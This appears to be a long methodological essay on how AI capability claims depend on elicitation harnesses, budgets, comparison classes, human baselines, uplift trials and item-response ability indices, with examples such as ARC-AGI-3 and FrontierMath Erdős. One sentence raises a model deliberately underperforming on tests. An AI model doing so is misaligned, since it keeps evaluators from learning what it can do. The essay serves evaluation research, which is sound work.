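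Harding and Sharadin would compare what models can do by finding the conditions in which each does best. They imagine two people, Kevin and Elyna, who can both spot forged Ming vases, though Elyna can perhaps do so only while humming show tunes. Testing both in the same silent room would hold back only Elyna. Similarly, models differ in their training and architecture, so the same prompt or harness may hamper one model more than another.

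Their condition about trying rules out prompts that contain the answers, but it doesn't rule out unequal effort by the evaluators. Suppose OpenAI's engineers spend a month on a harness for Astra and someone else spends an afternoon on one for Opus 5. Both models may be trying on every puzzle, but the comparison will still favour Astra. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Comparing that result with Astra's 62.7% could make Opus 5 look like the better player, but it would repeat the mistake that made Sol look 92 points worse than Astra.

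One remedy is to equalise the search for a harness instead of the harness itself. Each model could get the same number of engineering hours and the same budget for tuning on public games, then play unpublished games with the setup its engineers chose. The harnesses would differ, but neither side could win merely by spending more on the search. The result would still depend on the engineers' skill, so ideally one team, or each of several teams, would tune every model.

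Which comparison is more useful depends on what the reader will do with the model. A company that has one harness and plans to plug in whichever model is best needs scores from that harness. A company that will choose a model first and build around it will find scores obtained under each model's best conditions more useful. The developers of HELM, an evaluation framework, gave every model the same prompts because they considered prompts part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin object that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do. The distinction is sound, but many readers want to know what users can do.

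ARC Prize now intends to report results from both harnesses, clearly labelled. The labels help, but it can still be hard to test models under the same conditions. According to The Decoder, the July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface style that lacked some features. If two companies' interfaces treat a request differently, identical test code may let one model keep more of its own reasoning than the other.

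### Where the system ends

Part of this dispute is about what m refers to. If retained reasoning is part of Astra, the Standard harness tests an impaired Astra, but if it is part of the elicitation, the adapter helps Astra. The system boundary separates what counts as the system tested from what counts as its elicitation.

Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters, which together turn a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They exclude the software that splits text into tokens and the rule for choosing the next token. They admit that this boundary is largely conventional, and suggest that the more a feature stays fixed across all evaluations of a model, the more sense it makes to treat it as part of the model. When the software around a model becomes complex enough, they would rather say that its builders have made a new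 model.

The rule works well for products. In tests of a company's customer-service assistant, the model, hidden instructions, tools and memory stay the same, so they all belong to the assistant. Only the customer's message varies. For a system that takes no instructions, such as a program that sorts incoming post by department, there may be no elicitation left to name, because the post is the task and everything else is part of the system.

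A capability claim doesn't need to name the elicitation method separately when the system's name already covers its prompts and tools, though the claim still depends on them. For example, "The sorting program gets 97% of letters right" is true or false as it stands, because "the sorting program" includes its hidden instructions. If those instructions changed, the sentence would be a claim about a different program.

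Under this rule, the boundary between a model and its elicitation depends on which tests people have run. If every evaluation of Astra had used the Standard harness, that harness would have counted as part of Astra. It became part of the elicitation once ARC Prize also ran the Provider Adapter. A new test can't change what a model contains, so the boundary can only be a reporting convention. For a model like Astra, which people test in many ways, it is simpler to name the setup in the claim, as in "Astra with the Provider Adapter".

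Moving the boundary also affects whether a result is credited to the model or to the prompt. Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, consider a model that can add, and that can multiply when a prompt fully explains how to do so using addition. They think it is unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability the model already had or created a new one. If the prompt created it, an evaluator who credits the model with multiplication overestimates the model.

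We can at least ask what the elicitation method and the model each contributed. Suppose the question is 23 × 34. If the prompt adds only "think carefully" and the model answers 782, the model supplied both the method of multiplying and the arithmetic. If the prompt explains long multiplication, the prompt supplied the method and the model carried it out. If the model has a calculator, it contributes only the decision to use it and the right keystrokes. It would be natural to say that elicitation revealed a capability in the first case and created one in the last, but I doubt we have to choose between those descriptions in the second.

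If a model succeeds on new problems, the help it received didn't consist of the answers. The help may still have supplied the ability rather than revealed it, since instructions for long multiplication work on every pair of numbers, and so does a calculator. Harding and Sharadin offer a partial test for prompts. They think solved examples work partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it is attempting that task. Help that only gets the model to attempt the right task looks more like revealing an ability than supplying one.

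The ARC-AGI-3 adapter also seems closer to revealing a capability, since most of what it gives Astra is Astra's own earlier reasoning. Whether it does so doesn't matter to a buyer who will always use the adapter, but it matters more to someone who has to predict what the model will do in an untried harness.

### What the budget buys

In FrontierMath Erdős, from the research organisation Epoch AI, only some attempts have a fixed budget. It consists of 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In the official run, each model had one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable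 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts with the same pre-release version of Astra, some with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
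| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's official score is still 2 of 68, or 3%, because the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol. The two official solutions cost $218 and $247. With a limit of $200, neither attempt would have finished, and Astra would have scored zero, like the other four models.

Epoch AI discovered by accident that a higher spending limit would have added a third solution. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated its costs at Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. During that run, Astra disproved problem 1 at an actual cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom don't count that solution.

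The correction can't restore the run Adamczewski and Bloom intended. Astra had a tool for checking its remaining budget, but when Astra had spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. They acknowledge that a model with the correct figure might have worked differently. So the budget a model sees is worth recording along with the budget the evaluator enforces.

A quoted cost also depends on whether it includes failed attempts. Epoch AI puts the official run at roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems. The fourteen successful attempts cost only about $4,600, around 2% of the total. "Astra can solve problem 571 for $617" is true only of the attempt that worked, and nobody knew beforehand which one that would be.

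### Evidence that a system cannot do something

Suppose a model fails a task in 60 independent runs. If p is its true success rate, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 5%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of runs. Getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success.

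A ceiling of 5% may not be low enough. If the true rate were 4% and a hundred people tried once each, there would be a 98% chance of at least one success. After three failures in three independent attempts, an evaluator can rule out only success rates above 63%, at the same level of confidence. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one attempt out of three each, so an evaluator who stopped after two attempts could have missed either solution.

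Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts on 56 problems that Astra never solved. The formula should not be used to turn these 172 failures into an upper bound of 1.7%, because it is valid only when someone chooses the problems before seeing the results and the runs are independent. These 56 problems were grouped because Astra failed on them, and repeated attempts at one problem may well fail for the same reason.

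Even a sound bound applies only to the elicitation method that produced the failures. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize used 160 replays and reasoning traces to explain why GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. It concluded that GPT-5.5 often found the right idea but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. That diagnosis may be correct, but both scores came from the Standard harness, and a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after each move could produce the same symptom. Running GPT-5.5 another thousand times on that harness wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. Memory loss explains Opus 4.7's failures less well, because that model tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick to it.

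Anwar and colleagues say that prompting and further training often reveal new capabilities but can't rigorously show that a model lacks one. Under Harding and Sharadin's protocol, an evaluator concludes that a model is unable to do something if no set of conditions makes it succeed reliably, but the evaluator will have tried only several sets. A model might also deliberately do worse than it could, in which case repeating the same test won't help.

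As long as "cannot" means "under no elicitation", whoever believes in a hidden capability can reply to any failure that the evaluators should have tried harder. A budget improves matters:

for every e that costs at most B, S(m, t, e) < r

For example, an evaluator might claim that no method requiring at most $50,000 and two weeks of work by three engineers gets K to solve a tenth of the problems in a certain set. Anyone who finds a method that does this within the budget refutes the claim, but someone who succeeds by spending a million dollars does not.

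The claim still covers more methods than any team can try, so a failed search is evidence for it, not proof. The evidence is stronger the more likely the team was to find a method if one existed. We could estimate this likelihood by giving the team other models with abilities that somebody has already elicited, without revealing how. A team that elicits 19 of 20 such abilities within the budget deserves more trust when it finds nothing in K than a team that elicits eight.

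An evaluator has to specify what the budget covers. Astra's solution to problem 571 fits within $1,000 if B is the cost of the successful attempt, but probably not if B includes the search for it. The evaluator should also specify whether the team may train the model further. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the amount of computing this training needs. An evaluator could then report that no further training run using up to 1% of the computing used in the original training produced the capability.

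Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many from a batch of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least 12 of the 63 problems that Astra failed to solve in Epoch AI's first attempts were therefore solvable. But a proof from another system, or from Astra with a larger budget, doesn't refute the claim that Astra can't solve these problems in Epoch AI's harness for $300 each, because that claim covers only one system and one budget.

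## Naming the comparison class

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems in Epoch AI's official run, a score of 3%. Whether that is poor or remarkable depends on the comparison. A pupil who got 3% in a school exam would have done badly, but when Thomas Bloom chose these problems, no mathematician had solved any of them, as far as he knew.

### "Tall" and "good at"

"Tall" and "good" are gradable adjectives, which means that one thing can be taller or better than another. Whether something counts as tall or good usually depends on the group it is compared with, which the speaker may name, as in "tall for a jockey", or leave implicit.

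Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, treats "is tall" as a predicate with one place, which in any given context is true of some people, false of others, and neither true nor false of those in between. He rejects the analysis of "Sean is a tall man" as "Sean is taller than the average man", which gives "tall" a hidden second place. He argues that "taller" is made from "tall", so its meaning should come from the meaning of "tall".

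According to *Klein (1980)*, an online summary of the theory, the context supplies a comparison class for "tall", but Jude is taller than Leo if there is any class relative to which Jude is tall and Leo isn't. Likewise, "K is better at sums than L" would mean that, relative to some class, K is good at sums and L isn't. This explains why "K is good at sums" needs a specified comparison class, while a comparison between two named systems doesn't.

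Some gradable adjectives need no comparison class. A door is closed if it isn't open even slightly, whatever other doors are like. Similarly, "K's sums are flawless" is false if K makes a single error, however many errors others make. "Good at" is more like "tall", which does need a comparison class.

Naming a class may not be enough. Klein contrasts "tall", which has one scale, with "clever", which has several. In his example, Sue is better with numbers and Dick is better with people. If both skills matter and nobody has decided how to weigh them, "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is neither true nor false. Many capability words also have several scales.

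### Claims that do without a class

Calling K "expert-level" requires a comparison class, so someone has to decide who the experts are and whether K must match the average expert or the best one. "Superhuman" also requires one, because it could mean better than a typical person, better than nearly all specialists, or better than everyone who has ever lived. "K solves 70% of these problems under this setup" needs no comparison class because it gives a number.

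"Good at" is more flexible, because a purpose can set the standard instead of a group. Suppose the office manager can tolerate one wrong sum in a thousand, since each mistake costs her £20 to correct. "K is good enough at sums" then means that K gets at least 99.9% right, even if there is no other way of adding. K could be better than every accountant in the country and still not be good enough for her.

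Difficulty can also provide an absolute standard. An evaluator could use the kind of curve that Voudouris and colleagues propose to find the number of digits at which accuracy drops below 95%. Such a scale is still useful when no human can match the systems being tested. If K manages 40 digits and L manages 400, both may be superhuman at mental arithmetic, but only the number of digits shows how different they are.

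An absolute standard isn't enough when someone wants to know how a system compares with an alternative. An employer choosing between K and an accountant needs to know which makes fewer mistakes, and can't tell that from K's score of 99% alone.

### One score against three groups

Suppose a system scores 70% on a test that three groups of people have also taken, and that each group's scores are roughly normally distributed. The last two columns show the percentage of each group that the system beats at 70% and, after an upgrade, at 80%.

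| Group | Mean score | Standard deviation | Beaten by a score of 70% | Beaten by a score of 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 40 | 15 | 98% | 99.6% |
| Graduates | 65 | 10 | 69% | 93% |
| Experts | 80 | 8 | 11% | 50% |

For example, the original system's score of 70 is two standard deviations above the novices' mean, which is higher than about 98% of novices if their scores are normally distributed. A press release could truthfully say that the system beats 98% of people tested, if only novices were tested, while another could say that nearly nine in ten experts beat it.

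The choice of group also affects how large the upgrade looks. The system rose from near the bottom to the middle of the expert group, but it barely moved relative to novices because it had already beaten nearly all of them.

A small study is more likely than a large one to find that a system beats every human tested. About 2.3% of novices would score above the system's score of 70%. If the evaluator tests 24 novices, there is a 58% chance that none of them beats the system. With 200 novices, the chance is 1%.

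### The people who played ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize claims that humans can solve all of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. To establish this, it paid about 500 members of the public to play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness, ten people tried each game for the first time, without instructions, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

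"Humans can solve 100% of the games" therefore means that at least two people in ten finished each game. If exactly two in ten had finished each game, the claim would still be true, but the average participant would have finished only a fifth of the games. The claim also doesn't imply that any one person could finish them all.

People might also have done better with more encouragement. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's paper, reports that the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed evidently stopped well before the limit. ARC Prize paid $115 per session and only $5 more for each finished game, so a puzzled player had little reason to persist.

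With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which is a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried. If only four of ten players complete a level, a system that beats their median has done better than at least eight of the ten. All the players were beginners, so the result doesn't show how Astra compares with people who are good at such games, or with the same people after a week of practice.

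Beginners are a sensible comparison class for a benchmark about learning unfamiliar games, but the choice affects every AI system's score. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs to model their surroundings, explains that the official score compares the agent's actions on each level with the human count and applies a quadratic penalty for using more. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. If ARC Prize had used practised players who needed half as many actions as the beginners, an agent that matched the beginners would have scored about 25% instead of 100%.

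ARC Prize used a comparison class to build the scoring rule behind Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, although the score looks like a claim without one. The human counts are already on record, so the score won't change if people get better at puzzles.

The choice of games also affects the comparison. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A system that trails people on such games might be ahead on an ordinary selection of puzzles. Astra's result is more impressive because the games were chosen to favor people.

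### Better at what cost

A system can beat people on results while using far more resources. Astra needed fewer actions than people did, but its run with the adapter at maximum effort cost about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for finishing.

This is the problem Klein found with "clever". Astra is better at these games than the people ARC Prize tested when measured by actions, but worse when measured by price. "Astra is better than people at ARC-AGI-3" has no definite truth value until the speaker chooses a measure or combines the two. ARC Prize also prices the electricity that a player's brain uses, at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra costs hundreds of thousands of times that amount, but this compares the price of a commercial service with the cost of fuel alone.

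Costs can also change quickly. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC benchmark at around $3,000 per puzzle, when a person could solve one for about $5. Those figures are now out of date, but even then "human-level" was a poor summary, because a person could do the same work for far less.

### Debaters, canvassers and the public

"Superhuman at persuasion" has better support than most claims of this kind, because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people. The experiments involved 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either a human or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. As a control, other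 participants chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

The table shows how much further each group moved opinion than the control conversation did, and how far ahead of that group the AI systems were. All figures are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random members of the public | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
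| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | £24 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | About eight hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All four groups could also win bonuses, of up to £1,000 for everyone except the random members of the public. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the issues. Because the groups differed in pay and preparation as well as skill, the table isn't evidence that debaters are naturally more persuasive than canvassers.

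A study that compared AI only with random members of the public would have shown a lead nearly twice as large as a study that compared it only with debaters. A job title may not indicate how well someone will do in an experiment. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but did no better than amateurs who had won a tournament in the experiment's format. Typed conversation may not suit people used to talking, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat canvassers on a doorstep.

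"Better than expert humans" could still be false of the best individuals, since each figure is an average over a group. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects, and none was above the AI average. They pulled extreme results towards the group's mean, because someone with few conversations may just have been lucky. Without that correction, three persuaders appeared significantly better than AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance if everyone had been exactly as good as AI.

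The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. In this experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points over the uncoached debaters to 4.1 over the coached ones. The debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Shortening the AI's replies and slowing them down made a bigger difference. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

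AI is superhuman at persuasion in text conversations if it can write at its own speed, and about level with coached debaters if it can't. A campaign choosing between chatbots and volunteers should use the first comparison, because it would have no reason to slow the chatbots down. Someone who wants to know whether AI picks better arguments than people should give more weight to the second. The people were also restricted in that they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, both of which a real campaigner could do.

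In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

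The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's lead over all the human persuaders together was 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Anyone claiming that AI is superhuman at *lasting* persuasion would have to rely on that 1.5-point lead.

### What a fair human baseline needs

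*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, shows how much work a careful human baseline can take. It tests how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent runs the experiments, so the test doesn't depend on whether the researcher can program. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. These experts had the same coding agent as the models, the same 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and the same limit of 120 hours overall.

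At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a stricter standard than the average. In the invented expert group above, the mean score is 80, but the best of three experts would score about 87 on average. The best of a few experts is still far below the best in the world.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed roughly 1/2.3 of the experts' computing time to get the same result. This gives it a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn say that the multiplier depends on the tasks, the budget, the coding agent and the skill of the experts. "2.3 times as good as an expert" is therefore shorthand for a comparison with these particular experts.

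Even when models are compared with the same experts, their measured rate of progress depends on the measure used. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. They also compared final scores, ignoring compute, and by that measure the models' standing relative to the experts has doubled only every 14.6 months. A likely reason is that scores level off as a project goes on, so a slightly better researcher can reach an expert's final score much sooner.

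The conditions that someone should report for any human baseline are much the same as those for an AI system. They include:

- **Recruitment.** "Expert" can cover a wide range. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results, 74.4% of the people in the expert baseline had doctorates and 7.7% had only bachelor's degrees. The researchers matched each person to questions in their own field, which probably matters more than the degree.
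- **Pay.** A flat fee rewards people for finishing, and a bonus for good results gives them a reason to try hard. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, paid $70 to each participant who passed its quality checks, for up to about five hours' work. That may have motivated the high-school students in the study more than the engineers.
- **Time and practice.** People who have never seen the interface spend part of the test learning it. In *SciPredict*, people answered the same questions a second time after reading background material, to match the procedure for the models. But a person remembers the first round, while a model can start afresh.
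- **Tools.** *AwarenessBench* allowed pen and paper, calculators and dictionaries, and banned search engines and chatbots. *TasteVal* also barred its experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Measuring what unaided people can do requires barring them from using AI. But many researchers now work with AI, so a manager deciding whether to let a model run a project alone should compare it with researchers who have their usual tools. A model could beat experts working unaided but lose to the same experts working with a model's help.

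*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, covers most of this. Under the standard, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline should explain why they don't have one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reviewed three companies' reports from spring 2025 and found that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and left a few out altogether.

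### Uplift

Sometimes the important question is how much a system helps people, and not whether it beats them. Uplift is how much better people do at something with an AI system than without it. For a group of users u and a system m, it can be written as

S(u + m, t, e) − S(u, t, e′)

where e covers how the users may work with the system, and e′ covers what the control group may use instead. Researchers often report the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference. Either way, an uplift claim has a comparison class built in, because the people without the system set the standard. It also needs a user group, since a system that helps beginners may be useless to professionals.

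*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model part of the process of making a virus. A randomly selected 77 of them had the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The judges didn't know which group anyone was in.

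The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). This is no evidence of uplift, but it isn't strong evidence against it. With so few successes, the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

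They later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The probability of any improvement is about 86%. Since the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, it deserves less weight than a planned one. But people in the AI group also tended to get further through the tasks, which suggests that the models gave some help.

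The trial tested what novices could get out of the models, which may be much less than the models could provide. Participants wrote their own prompts after four hours of general training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The trial blocked all AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines, so it doesn't measure uplift over the internet as most people now use it.

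The figure of 1.4 shouldn't be applied to other users. If 80% of trained biologists can already do a task, no system can make them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, because that would be 112%. They might still gain more than novices on harder work, since Hong and colleagues suggest that experts are better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions. The trial had no trained biologists, so it can't show which effect is larger.

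The figure of 2.62 is the upper end of an estimate for models that were current in the summer of 2025, so later models might exceed it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems. The trial does support the modest claim that mid-2025 models probably didn't more than triple novices' chances on a typical task of this kind, compared with the internet alone.

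A new trial could keep the same tasks and recruitment and change only the models. It would need its own control group, because the internet and the people using it have changed too. The trial would also need to be larger. If 6.6% of the control group succeeded again, the researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the rate.

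## Ability scores that name no task

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The score is stated without a task, an elicitation method or a group of people. If "Astra's capability is 167" is true or false as it stands, a capability claim may not need any of the three. Scores of this kind come from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare pupils who took different tests.

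### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory gives each system an ability, θ, and each problem a difficulty, b. In its simplest version, known as the Rasch model, the probability that the system solves the problem is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

If ability θ is 2 and difficulty b is 1, the success rate is 73%. If ability equals difficulty, it is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every problem by about 2.7.

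The analyst estimates θ and b from a record of which systems solved which problems, choosing the values that make that record most probable. This method can compare even two systems that never attempted the same problem. Suppose tests A and B each consist of equally hard problems, and system M gets 50% on A and 73% on B. M's ability then equals A's difficulty and is one unit above B's. System K gets 73% on A, so its ability is one unit above A's difficulty. System L gets 73% on B, so its ability is one unit above B's difficulty and equal to A's. K's ability is therefore one unit higher than L's, and the formula predicts that K would get 88% on B.

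Adding 10 to every θ and every b changes none of these predictions, because 12 − 11 equals 2 − 1. The data determine only the differences, so "K's ability is 2" means nothing until someone anchors the scale, for example by giving one particular problem a difficulty of zero. Many versions also give each problem a slope, which multiplies θ − b and determines how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones. The unit is then arbitrary too, since doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope gives the same predictions. Such a scale needs two anchors, like a thermometer marked at the freezing and boiling points of water.

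"K is one unit abler than L" names no task, but in the Rasch model it implies that K has better odds than L of solving each problem the model covers. So it is still a claim about tasks, generalized over all of them. It fails for pairs like the adder that can't carry and the adder limited to six digits, since each beats the other on some sums.

### Who else took the test

Voudouris and colleagues object to item response theory because K's estimated ability can shift when an analyst adds stronger systems or removes weaker ones, even though K hasn't changed.

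An anchor, such as one system whose ability is permanently set at zero, removes part of the problem. Suppose the analyst instead sets the average ability of the tested systems at zero, and K scores 2. If several strong systems join and raise the average by one unit, K drops to 1, although its lead over each of the original systems is the same. With the anchor, K's score would not have changed.

An anchor doesn't help if the gaps between systems change. Suppose the new systems are unusually good at programming. They solve programming problems that the older systems often failed, so the analyst lowers the estimated difficulty of these problems relative to the rest. An older system that took mostly programming tests then gets less credit for passing them, and may fall behind one that took mostly law exams.

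*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tests how stable the difficulties are by estimating them from 12 models, then re-estimating them with each model left out in turn. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones. This is reassuring, but a correlation stays the same if the whole scale shifts or stretches, and dropping one of 12 models is a smaller change than adding a new generation of models.

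The analyst could also estimate the difficulties once and freeze them. K's ability would then depend only on K's own answers, although the difficulties would still reflect whichever systems took the test first. A more complete remedy is to measure difficulty without using any AI system's results, for example by counting the digits and carries in a sum. Voudouris and colleagues accept that this would answer their objection, which is only to analyses that infer difficulty from performance. They point out that psychologists studying working memory can predict from theory which recall tasks will be harder. METR's time horizon also measures difficulty without using AI results, by timing how long people take on each task, but this makes a group of people part of the scale.

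### What Astra's 167 means

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single problems. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the available scores, then shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end do little to locate it.

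Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Fewer than one in five possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. They used the WinoGrande benchmark to set the scale's zero and unit, and GPT-5's ability score was 2.65. Its score is now 150, mostly because Epoch AI chose different anchors for the scale.

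The percentage by which one score exceeds another depends on where Epoch AI put its anchors. Astra's 167 is 11% more than GPT-5's 150, but with anchors at 30 and 50, Astra would have scored 67, which is 34% more than GPT-5's 50. Neither percentage measures how much more capable Astra is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values meaningless by themselves. The 17-point difference between Astra and GPT-5 is meaningful, and it equals 85% of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the difference is about 15 months of progress.

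Anyone who wants to know what Astra can do with those 17 points has to bring tasks back in. Epoch AI gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following expected scores, which are predictions and not results:

| Model | Index | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
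| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 85% | 99% |

Actual scores can differ systematically from such predictions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field.

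The index names no task, but a reader can't interpret a score of 167 without knowing what other models scored or what the score predicts on particular benchmarks. By contrast, "K gets 95% of two-digit sums right" names a task but can be understood without reference to any other system. The anchors differ from an ordinary comparison class because they set the unit rather than the standard for being good, but the reader still needs them to interpret a score.

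An index score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, an online note about the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version of the index, mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The same model could therefore have two different index scores, both correct. "167 on Epoch AI's public index" is a more complete claim than "167", and by naming the index it refers to the collection of tasks the index uses.

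The formula has no term for elicitation. Ho and colleagues explain that Epoch AI's own tests use consistent setups, but that outside results generally don't use the same harness for every model on a benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores, and relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the bias. Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method* reports that the index now takes each model's strongest result across all settings. If so, the index reflects what a model can do under at least one elicitation method, but only among the settings that somebody has tried.

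The effect could be large on a single benchmark. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 98.6% with the other. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as ARC-AGI, those scores would imply capabilities about 18 points apart, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and Astra. The index combines many benchmarks, so the choice of harness on one should change the overall score far less.

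### Eighteen scales of demand

ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with demand levels", replaces the single ability with 18 and rates the difficulty of problems without looking at which systems solve them. The 18 abilities, which the ADeLe Team chose in advance, include reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences.

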